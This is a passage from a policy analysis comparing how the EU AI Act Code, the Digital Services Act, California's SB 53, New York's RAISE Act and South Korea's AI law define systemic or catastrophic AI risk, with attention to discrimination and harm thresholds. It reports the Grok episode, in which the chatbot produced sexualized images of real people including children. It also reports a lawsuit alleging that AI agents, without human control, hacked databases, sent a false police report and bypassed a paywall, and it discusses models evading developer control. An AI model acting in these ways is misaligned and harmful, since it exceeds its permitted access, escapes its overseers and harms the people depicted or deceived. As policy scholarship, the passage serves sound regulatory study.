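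OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a public summary of the framework that the Code requires, gives an example of these tiers. For biological and chemical threats, a Tier 1 model gives little more help than a search engine, or gives experts a minor boost. A Tier 2 model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

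OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases from one model to the next add up. The Act's definition has no fixed baseline. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

Still, a company that writes its own risk tiers can set them wherever it likes. GovAI finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Code also accepts verbal estimates of risk, such as "moderate", which one company might use for a danger that another calls "critical". Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers make such choices, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing, without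 having to disclose that they are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help with comparisons, but a company could still openly accept too much risk.

Tiers based on capability work better for risks from weapons and hacking than for risks to rights. A model that is better at designing viruses is generally more dangerous, but a more capable model may discriminate less than an older one, or in ways that are harder to notice. A provider could use another measure, such as the gap in rejection rates between equally qualified groups, but it would then have to write down how much discrimination it was prepared to accept. Few companies would want such a record, which gives them another reason not to identify discrimination as a systemic risk.

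The Code also requires less when a model's level of risk is familiar. Measure 3.5 normally requires a provider to give independent evaluators free access to its model after release. The provider is exempt for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which broadly means that it is no more capable on relevant benchmarks and that nothing else suggests a materially higher risk. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been assessed under the Code, provided the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

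### How discrimination left the list

The first draft, in November 2024, named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer among the risks that every signatory had to assess. That draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final safety chapter.

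Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, objected to this ranking of harms. The Act's definition mentions fundamental rights alongside public health and safety and gives none of them priority. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act made a similar complaint to the Commission in March 2025. They argued that a voluntary code should not narrow the law, and that companies should have to assess risks to rights and democracy.

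The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. It kept discrimination off the list of specified risks but made the search for other risks compulsory, with fundamental rights as one of its five starting points. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, says the final version "tries to split the difference".

The argument is likely to return if the Commission revises the Code. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, became a co-chair of the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026. This gives one of the critics a formal place to raise the argument.

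### Does the list leave a gap?

Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information could threaten society and democratic institutions as seriously as the specified risks do. They acknowledge the open route for addressing other risks but consider it too indirect, because providers or the AI Office might not use it for these harms.

The drafters defended a narrow focus in a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because the Act's definition centers on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for such risks. If it did, the open route would be of little use against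 discrimination, which older models also produce.

This is largely right as a reading of the Act. It supports listing CBRN weapons, loss of control and sophisticated cyberattacks, all of which depend heavily on what a model can do. Manipulation fits less well, because older models can write propaganda too, and the harm depends a great deal on who distributes it. The drafters therefore emphasized models that *significantly enhance* the ability to persuade or deceive. They could have described discrimination in the same way, for example by covering advanced models that let employers automate a whole hiring process that people used to check.

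Companies were also concerned about cost. According to Hacker and colleagues, adding rights to the list would have made compliance costs harder to predict. When Anthropic explained its decision to sign, it emphasized catastrophic risks, particularly CBRN weapons. It also valued the Code's flexibility. The concern about cost is reasonable, since "risks to fundamental rights" could cover almost anything a chatbot does. A narrow entry for large-scale discrimination in jobs, credit and public services would have been much easier to budget for.

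The best argument for leaving rights off the list is that other EU rules already protect them. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Data protection law covers personal information, and large platforms have their own duties. An assessment by the model's provider could duplicate this work, and the provider often knows less about a hiring tool than the company that built it.

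But those laws mostly apply to one product or use at a time. In the earlier example, a hundred employers use hiring tools that share one faulty model. An employer that tests its own tool finds a ten percent error rate, which may seem tolerable. It can't see that the other 99 employers reject the same ten people. The model's provider is best placed to look for a shared fault, but those laws don't clearly require it to.

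### What providers have assessed

Published frameworks suggest that leading companies address only the four specified risks. OpenAI's framework covers exactly those four. So does Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, which Anthropic says adds sabotage by AI to loss of control. Neither company lists a separate risk to fundamental rights.

OpenAI wrote one document to comply with both the EU Code and a Californian law on catastrophic risk. It defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Neither figure appears in the Act or the Code. The word "including" allows for other harms, but discrimination would rarely meet the standard these examples set, because it seldom happens in a single incident. OpenAI's description of manipulation mentions elections and democratic processes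 but omits the Code's references to fundamental rights and protected characteristics.

Manipulation is also the risk on which OpenAI has done the least. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and has published no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three specified risks but is still developing a method for this one. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before release. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which become visible mainly when people run them. Even so, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code here, and a company that can leave a specified risk only partly assessed has little reason to add other risks to its list voluntarily.

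The methods that companies use to find unknown risks are also poorly suited to detecting discrimination. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies' safety frameworks and found that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on adversarial testing, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic's policy did not specify how to identify new areas of risk before release. Testers can recognize a dangerous recipe in a single answer, but they would need thousands of comparable decisions to show that a model rejects one group slightly more often.

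The public frameworks may omit risks that are covered in the unredacted versions signatories give the AI Office. A company can also test for bias outside the Code's process, but then it doesn't have to set an acceptable level of discrimination or hold back a model that exceeds it.

The AI Office could encourage wider use of the open route without revising the Code. If it sent signatories evidence that a shared model was rejecting the same applicants everywhere, Measure 2.1 would require them to consider it. The office can also ask a company which risks to rights it considered and why it dropped them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026.

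## The Digital Services Act: a list of rights and social harms

The Code of Practice lets each AI company decide whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk. By contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on fundamental rights at least once a year, even when the harm is familiar and the technology is ordinary. The DSA is the closest thing Brazil's legislators have to a working precedent, because companies have been writing risk reports under it since 2023.

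### The threshold and the list

Article 33 covers services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates each service individually. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) reports 28 designated services after the August 2026 additions.

The threshold measures reach, so a platform doesn't lose its status because a competitor has built something more advanced. This is why Hacker and colleagues consider the DSA more future-proof than the AI Act. A platform can still lose its status by shrinking. The European Commission's list of designated services shows that Stripchat, an adult webcam site, lost its status in May 2025, with an audience below 45 million. Removing a platform's status because it shrank is easier to justify than removing it because a competitor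 advanced, since a smaller audience usually means fewer people face the harm.

Article 34 does not define systemic risk. It requires companies to assess any such risk that comes from the design or functioning of the service and its "related systems", or from the way people use it. The assessment must include four groups of risk:

1. the spread of illegal content
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
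3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

These groups are a minimum, so a company must look beyond them. The reference to how people use the service also covers deliberate misuse, which the definition in Brazil's bill does not mention.

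Article 34 names mostly individual rights. It does not name education or work, but a company would have to consider them too if its service affected them. The DSA presupposes that these rights apply between a platform and its users, which Hacker and colleagues call controversial because the EU Charter mainly binds public bodies. This objection is weaker for a risk report than for a lawsuit, because the company has to examine and reduce harm to people's exercise of their rights even if nobody proves that it violated the Charter.

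The DSA also differs from the AI Act in how it assumes risks spread. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread under the DSA as horizontal, from user to user, whereas a fault in a model spreads vertically into the products that companies build on it. The hundred hiring tools that share one faulty model would fall outside the DSA because none of them is a platform or search engine with 45 million users.

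### What the yearly cycle has produced

Each year, a company identifies its risks, judges how severe and probable they are, and takes measures against them under Article 35. It pays an outside auditor to check whether it has complied, and it publishes the results. It must also assess its risks again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

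Regulators then summarize the risks in a yearly overview. The European Board for Digital Services, which consists of the national regulators, published the first one with the Commission on November 18, 2025. According to eucrim, it sorted the recurring risks into four main areas, beginning with illegal content such as illegal products and terrorist material. The overview helps regulators see which risks platforms have in common, but recurrence alone doesn't show how much harm a risk does.

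The reports can be little help on that point. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three annual reports by the social network X. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item", reasoning that its controls were managing it. This rating combines the amount of abuse material with X's opinion of its own safeguards, so a reader can't work out either one. Vergnolle also found that X approached the protection of minors mostly by checking users' ages. Age checks don't protect a child who appears in an abusive image but has never used the platform.

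The European Commission has preliminarily found similar weaknesses at Meta. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) concludes that Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of these ads use AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have grown rich from an investment. The risk stayed largely the same over Meta's first four annual reports, so the yearly audits evidently did not force a change either. Meta can still contest the finding.

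Even in that case, the Commission described exposure rather than harm. It cited millions of deceptive advertisements and billions of impressions (times an advertisement appeared on a screen), but gave no total for the money people lost. Money is much easier to count than lost privacy or dignity. If four years of reports and an investigation have not produced a public figure for fraud losses, the reports are unlikely to contain good figures for harm to rights.

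The Commission has begun to demand that platforms measure systemic risk, at least from illegal goods. RTP's *Comissão Europeia multa Temu em 200 milhões por riscos para a saúde* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to diligently identify, analyze and assess the systemic risks from illegal products. Temu's action plan, which the Commission accepted in October, commits the company to "reliable metrics" that show whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). An inspector can buy a sample of toys and count the unsafe ones, but there is no comparable test for how far a recommendation feed has damaged public debate.

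### Vague terms and political choices

Some critics object to the list itself, and better reports would not answer them. Without a definition, a platform can negotiate over what the terms require, and a government can press for the reading it prefers. Hacker and colleagues cite Griffin, who stresses that turning broad values into specific measures involves normative choices and power struggles among regulators, platforms, civil society and experts. For instance, Article 34 puts both dignity and free expression in the second group and does not rank one above the other. A platform that stopped its chatbot from editing any photograph of a real person would prevent a great deal of abuse but also some political satire.

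Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe what they call the convergence problem, which Hacker and colleagues also summarize. Computer scientists, social scientists, risk engineers and lawyers can each model the same risk legitimately and reach incompatible results, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose among them. Suppose one team counts the sexualized images on a platform, while another surveys how many women have stopped posting photographs of themselves. A new filter could halve the number of images even if none of the women resumed posting. The company could then truthfully report that the risk had fallen by half, although the second team had found no improvement.

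Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds that a vaguer framework delegates more political discretion, and that it is unclear how much is delegated and to whom. Palumbo considers the democratic basis of the digital rules weaker than that of financial supervision, where supervisors have relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators. The comparison is fair for the indicators, but it overstates how clearly finance defines systemic risk, because economists never settled on a definition.

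The delegation is more serious for some risks than for others. Sexual abuse images of children are illegal, so the Commission has little to decide about whether they are harmful. It has to use much more judgment about "civic discourse", while under what Vergnolle describes as intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

Still, an open list can reach harms that legislators did not spell out. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into an "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Another preliminary finding, announced in November in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending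 similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image, because of what a user watched before.

Article 34 mentions neither feature, but both can harm mental well-being, and one of the law's recitals refers to behavioral addiction. If the law had used a closed list of harmful features, each addition would have required an amendment. But without such a list, a company may not learn what the law requires of its feed until the Commission accuses it of a breach. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the November findings also have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds, so later companies get more warning.

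The Code of Practice for AI models is also open-ended, but it leaves most fundamental rights to the company's search for further risks, whereas the DSA requires companies to consider those rights.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. According to Vergnolle, they needed only a picture and a few words, and some of the people were children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the chatbot posted at least 1.8 million sexualized pictures of women over nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle, citing the same group, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

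Hacker and colleagues call the episode a nearly perfect example of the risk of building a model into a platform. Someone could have made the same pictures in private with a separate image tool, but on X the tool that made an image also published it, and the platform's recommender system could then show it to more people.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings to investigate whether X diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The proceedings also cover whether X met its duty to assess Grok's features, and send the Commission a report, before deploying them. In addition, the Commission extended an investigation of X's recommender systems that it had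 begun in December 2023.

The announcement names risks from the first and fourth groups in Article 34. It does not name the second group, fundamental rights, although undressing someone in a picture without consent affects their dignity and privacy. The Commission may have chosen the groups that are easier to prove. It can establish that content is illegal by pointing to another law, whereas an argument based on rights would have to address the free expression of the users who made the images. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* suggests that the case may be an important early test of whether the DSA can deal with generative AI built into a platform. But because the announcement leaves out fundamental rights, Brazil may learn less from the case than one would hope about proving a "significant impact" on them.

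None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although it has been used on the platform since 2024, according to Commission background notes reprinted by IT-Online. Whether X could leave it out depends on what counts as a "related system". Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. Grok has three variants, and this conclusion is easiest to accept for the one that answers people inside X, where the images appeared.

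X could omit the tool that produced child sexual abuse material because each company decides what its own assessment covers. The wording of the list did not cause this failure, since such material belongs in the first group on any reading. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring every platform to list the AI tools built into its service, including those the platform considers harmless.

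By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an outcome. In July it accepted an action plan from X, but Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the plan concerned an earlier fine of €120 million.

Ten months is not unusually long for a DSA case. By the dates on the Commission's list, it took about 19 months from opening proceedings to fine Temu, almost two years to fine X in the earlier case and 28 months to fine AliExpress. At that pace, a fine can punish a company and deter others, but it can't contain images that spread within days. The Commission can act faster through interim measures. In April 2024 it announced that it intended to impose them on TikTok Lite, a version of the app, and TikTok suspended the features in question within two days.

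The EU has added a ban on "nudification" tools to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. For X they probably are not, since the DSA already applied to it. But many such tools come from small apps that will never have 45 million users, so the DSA's duty to assess systemic risk does not cover them.

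### When a model sits inside a platform

A model embedded in a designated platform or search engine can come under both the DSA and the AI Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to keep companies from doing the same work twice. Because the DSA's rules on risk already apply to such a model, the corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

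The exception could be large. A report about posts and advertisements is unlikely to cover whether a model could help somebody design a virus or whether people could shut the model down. The Code of Practice treats those dangers as central, and they would generally still need an assessment under the AI Act. The presumption matters more for manipulation and harm to rights, where the two laws overlap. The presumption covers only "corresponding" duties, which presumably leaves out the duty to keep a model secure against theft.

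Grok exposes the main weakness of Recital 118. Applied mechanically, the recital would presume that duties concerning a model had been met based on platform reports that never mention the model. A court would probably resist that result, because a recital cannot override the articles of the Act. The text would be safer if the presumption applied only to risks that the platform's report had assessed. The recital also leaves unclear what happens when a platform licenses its model from another company, which may know nothing about the platform's assessment.

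Hacker and colleagues argue that giving priority to the DSA can work only if companies assess platform and model risks together. They propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" that covers how AI changes a platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which dangers arise only from the combination. In one of their examples, Microsoft's search engine Bing, testing the chatbot for errors is not enough, because placing it in a search engine changes how people find information and lets one error reach a very large audience. They add that the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus went further than Recital 118, because it would have left advance investigations of such hybrids to the Commission's DSA team.

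### ChatGPT as a search engine

The overlap now extends to ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so it has not yet published a risk report under them.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT meets that definition when it searches the web, and its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's audience and that the chatbot often answers without searching. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service".

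It is unclear how much of that hybrid the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering information retrieval but not chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and they see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. Their argument resembles Vergnolle's about Grok, so a decision against X could settle much of the question for OpenAI.

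If the Digital Services Act covers ChatGPT's chat function, OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights that its own framework for AI models leaves out. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover elections, public health, minors, mental well-being and media pluralism, the last because the sources ChatGPT cites affect which publishers people see. Approved outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks.

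If only search counts, the boundary will be awkward. Suppose ChatGPT gives a voter the wrong date for an election, and the voter misses it. The assessment would cover the error if the chatbot had looked the date up on the web, but not if the model had produced the same date from its training.

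## Laws that count deaths and damage

The Digital Services Act lists kinds of harm without stating how large any of them has to be. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, sets thresholds for the number of victims and the dollar amount of damage. It regulates "catastrophic risk" rather than systemic risk. New York has since adopted the same definition. Illinois also has a law on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank.

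### California's definition

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

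- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Exceeding either total is enough, but a court could not add the two together. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither, because each requires "more than" the stated number. Thirty deaths and thirty serious injuries would probably be enough, because the law seems to count the dead and the seriously injured together, although it doesn't define "serious injury".

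Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. An AI accident that wiped $100 billion off the stock market but did little other harm would not qualify.

The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It excludes information that anyone can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can disregard instructions that are already in a textbook, but not instructions available only from a rival's chatbot. This exclusion is stricter than the EU definition, which lets a provider point to older models that pose the same danger.

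The threshold for the number of victims was a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. According to the committee's later analysis, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk and added the exclusions for public information, share values and federal activity.

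### Who has to comply

California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is well above the EU's threshold, but its developer would have to train it on about 41 trillion tokens, instead of 15.6 trillion, to reach California's.

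Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would face no fine under that law.

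The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold for that category. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

California's legislators were more candid than the EU's about why they limited the law to a few companies. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller firms, and they acknowledged that models from those firms, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Hacker and colleagues want the EU to be equally candid.

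The compute threshold may be too high to cover the frontier. According to Jared Kaplan, some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it, so they would not be frontier models under SB 53, however dangerous they were. The whistleblower chapter is broader because its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers any of a frontier developer's foundation models. The law could therefore protect an employee who assesses such risks and reports a danger that the company had no duty to include in its framework.

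By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It is not required to review the thresholds for deaths and dollar damage.

### New York's change of numbers

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) originally had a different definition from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text, so older summaries can mislead. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts New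 York's threshold of 100 deaths with California's 50. The current law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has California's definition almost word for word and the same compute and revenue tests.

An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, used the term "critical harm". The table compares it with the final definition.

| | Earlier RAISE text | Final RAISE text and SB 53 |
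|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to property, excluding share values |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |
| Crimes by a model | Those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight |
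| Evading control | Not a separate ground | A separate ground |

The final definition can cover less than the earlier text, despite requiring fewer victims, because the harm must come from a single incident. Ten incidents that each killed 30 people could have counted as 300 deaths under the earlier text, but none of them counts under the final one. The final definition also lists fewer crimes. The earlier text could have covered a fatal accident recklessly caused by a model with little human supervision, but the final list omits manslaughter.

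The earlier version also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The final text dropped this rule, so a capable distilled model can fall outside the law if its own training stayed below the threshold.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has grounds for a reasonable belief that the incident occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the penalty for a second violation can reach $3 million. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must report every year and recommend any changes to the law, which could include its numerical thresholds.

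### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute that preempts either law. SB 53 does not apply where a conflict with federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state AI regulation, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

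Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, so the category would remain in law even if the state laws did not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give the federal government power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care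 on their developers.

Neither had become law when the midterm elections changed the balance in Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the new Congress could set a federal standard.

### South Korea's two kinds of duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), combines a numerical test with one based on rights. Its safety duties for the most advanced AI, which officials called a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), are the first only among individual countries, because the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025.

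South Korea's safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, for which the science ministry set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The threshold measures computing, so the duties can apply without the operator predicting 50 casualties.

Separate duties cover "high-impact" AI, which Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes as systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists areas where this can happen, including student assessment. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows that the government can add others by presidential decree. Operators must document their safety measures, let people intervene and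 have a plan to protect users. They must also "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights, a weak duty because a company can make an effort and still produce a poor assessment.

Korea has a way to make a rights-based test more predictable without specifying a number of victims. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a guideline with criteria and examples for each sector, including recruitment and loans. It also describes a formal procedure for confirming whether a system is high-impact, with expert advice if necessary, which a company can use when it isn't sure whether its effect on rights is "significant." Brazil's bill uses a similarly vague phrase but has no comparable procedure for its definition of systemic risk.

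The two sets of duties leave a gap, however. If a hundred hiring tools share one faulty model, the high-impact rules focus on the tools rather than the model. The safety duties apply to the model only if it is above the compute threshold, and a model below the threshold can be good enough to sort job applications.

Enforcement may also be light at first. In September 2025 the South Korean government planned a grace period of at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft decree made the law's regulatory functions largely symbolic by delaying its consequences and minimizing its reach.

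### What a number settles

A numerical threshold shortens disputes about whether a harm is large enough to qualify. If an autonomous cyberattack on a hospital network killed 60 patients, a court applying SB 53 could count the deaths instead of deciding whether they were a "significant impact" or affected "society as a whole". Companies also know what size of disaster to plan for, and two companies that assess catastrophic risk are at least assessing harms of the same size.

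A fixed number also keeps "catastrophic" from becoming a label applied only after the event, which Schwarcz warned against. But one law's numbers can end up in documents written for other rules, as they did in OpenAI's framework for the EU Code of Practice.

Counting deaths and damage gives less certainty than it appears to, because SB 53 does not define a "single incident". Suppose a model writes malicious code that spreads through 200 hospitals over a month, and one patient dies in each of 60 of them. A prosecutor would argue that this was one incident because the same code caused every death, while the developer would argue that deaths in different hospitals on different days were separate incidents. Insurers and their customers have long disputed the same question, because many policies limit what the insurer pays for each event.

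### What the count leaves out

Discrimination doesn't meet any part of the definition. When hiring tools at a hundred employers reject the same ten people, nobody dies, and a job that a person never had is probably not property. Even if a court counted lost wages as property damage, 20,000 people would have to lose more than $50,000 each in one incident to pass $1 billion. Unfair rejection also isn't among the listed kinds of conduct.

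Loss of trust in information is even harder to fit into these definitions. If voters stopped believing real recordings because fakes were so common, the harm could be serious, but nobody could measure it in deaths or dollars of property damage, or give a date when it happened.

The argument for this narrow scope is that other laws cover other harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact. A separate law for weapons and cyberattacks is reasonable because they need different tests and experts. But the argument works only where the other laws exist and apply to the company that made the model.

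AEI defends the state laws by arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but not to limit it to disasters with more than 50 victims. California could also have required developers to disclose what they know about discrimination.

Thresholds for deaths and damage leave out slow or scattered harms even when the law lists the conduct that causes them. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies under California's general law on unfair competition. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents, acting without human control, tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall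 to reach Georgia's vote counts. It adds that companies were reportedly investigating thousands of similar events. None of these four incidents, as the complaint describes them, comes close to the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the law that sets the threshold does not add incidents together.

Small incidents can still be evidence of catastrophic risk. A model that keeps evading control may well do so later with worse results, and a developer that ignored this would assess that risk poorly. But a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into a database without deceiving the developer or hurting anyone.

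The state has also brought a claim that can succeed without 50 casualties. On November 15, 2026, the attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

### The missing number for probability

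SB 53 and the RAISE Act set numerical thresholds for how severe a disaster must be. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but neither law specifies how likely a disaster must be for the risk to count as material.

Suppose one model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 50% chance each year of causing one that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year for the first model and 20 for the second. Yet the second model's risk is catastrophic under either law only if enough other people are seriously injured or the property damage exceeds $1 billion. The first model's risk is catastrophic if a 1-in-10,000 chance is "material", which can't be determined from the text of either law.

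A developer doesn't know the probability either. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, it might multiply the chance that someone tries to use the model for one this year, the chance that the model then gives expert-level help despite its safeguards, and the chance that the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If one team puts each chance at 10 percent and another puts each at 1 percent, their estimates will be 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a thousandfold difference even though both teams define a catastrophe the same way.

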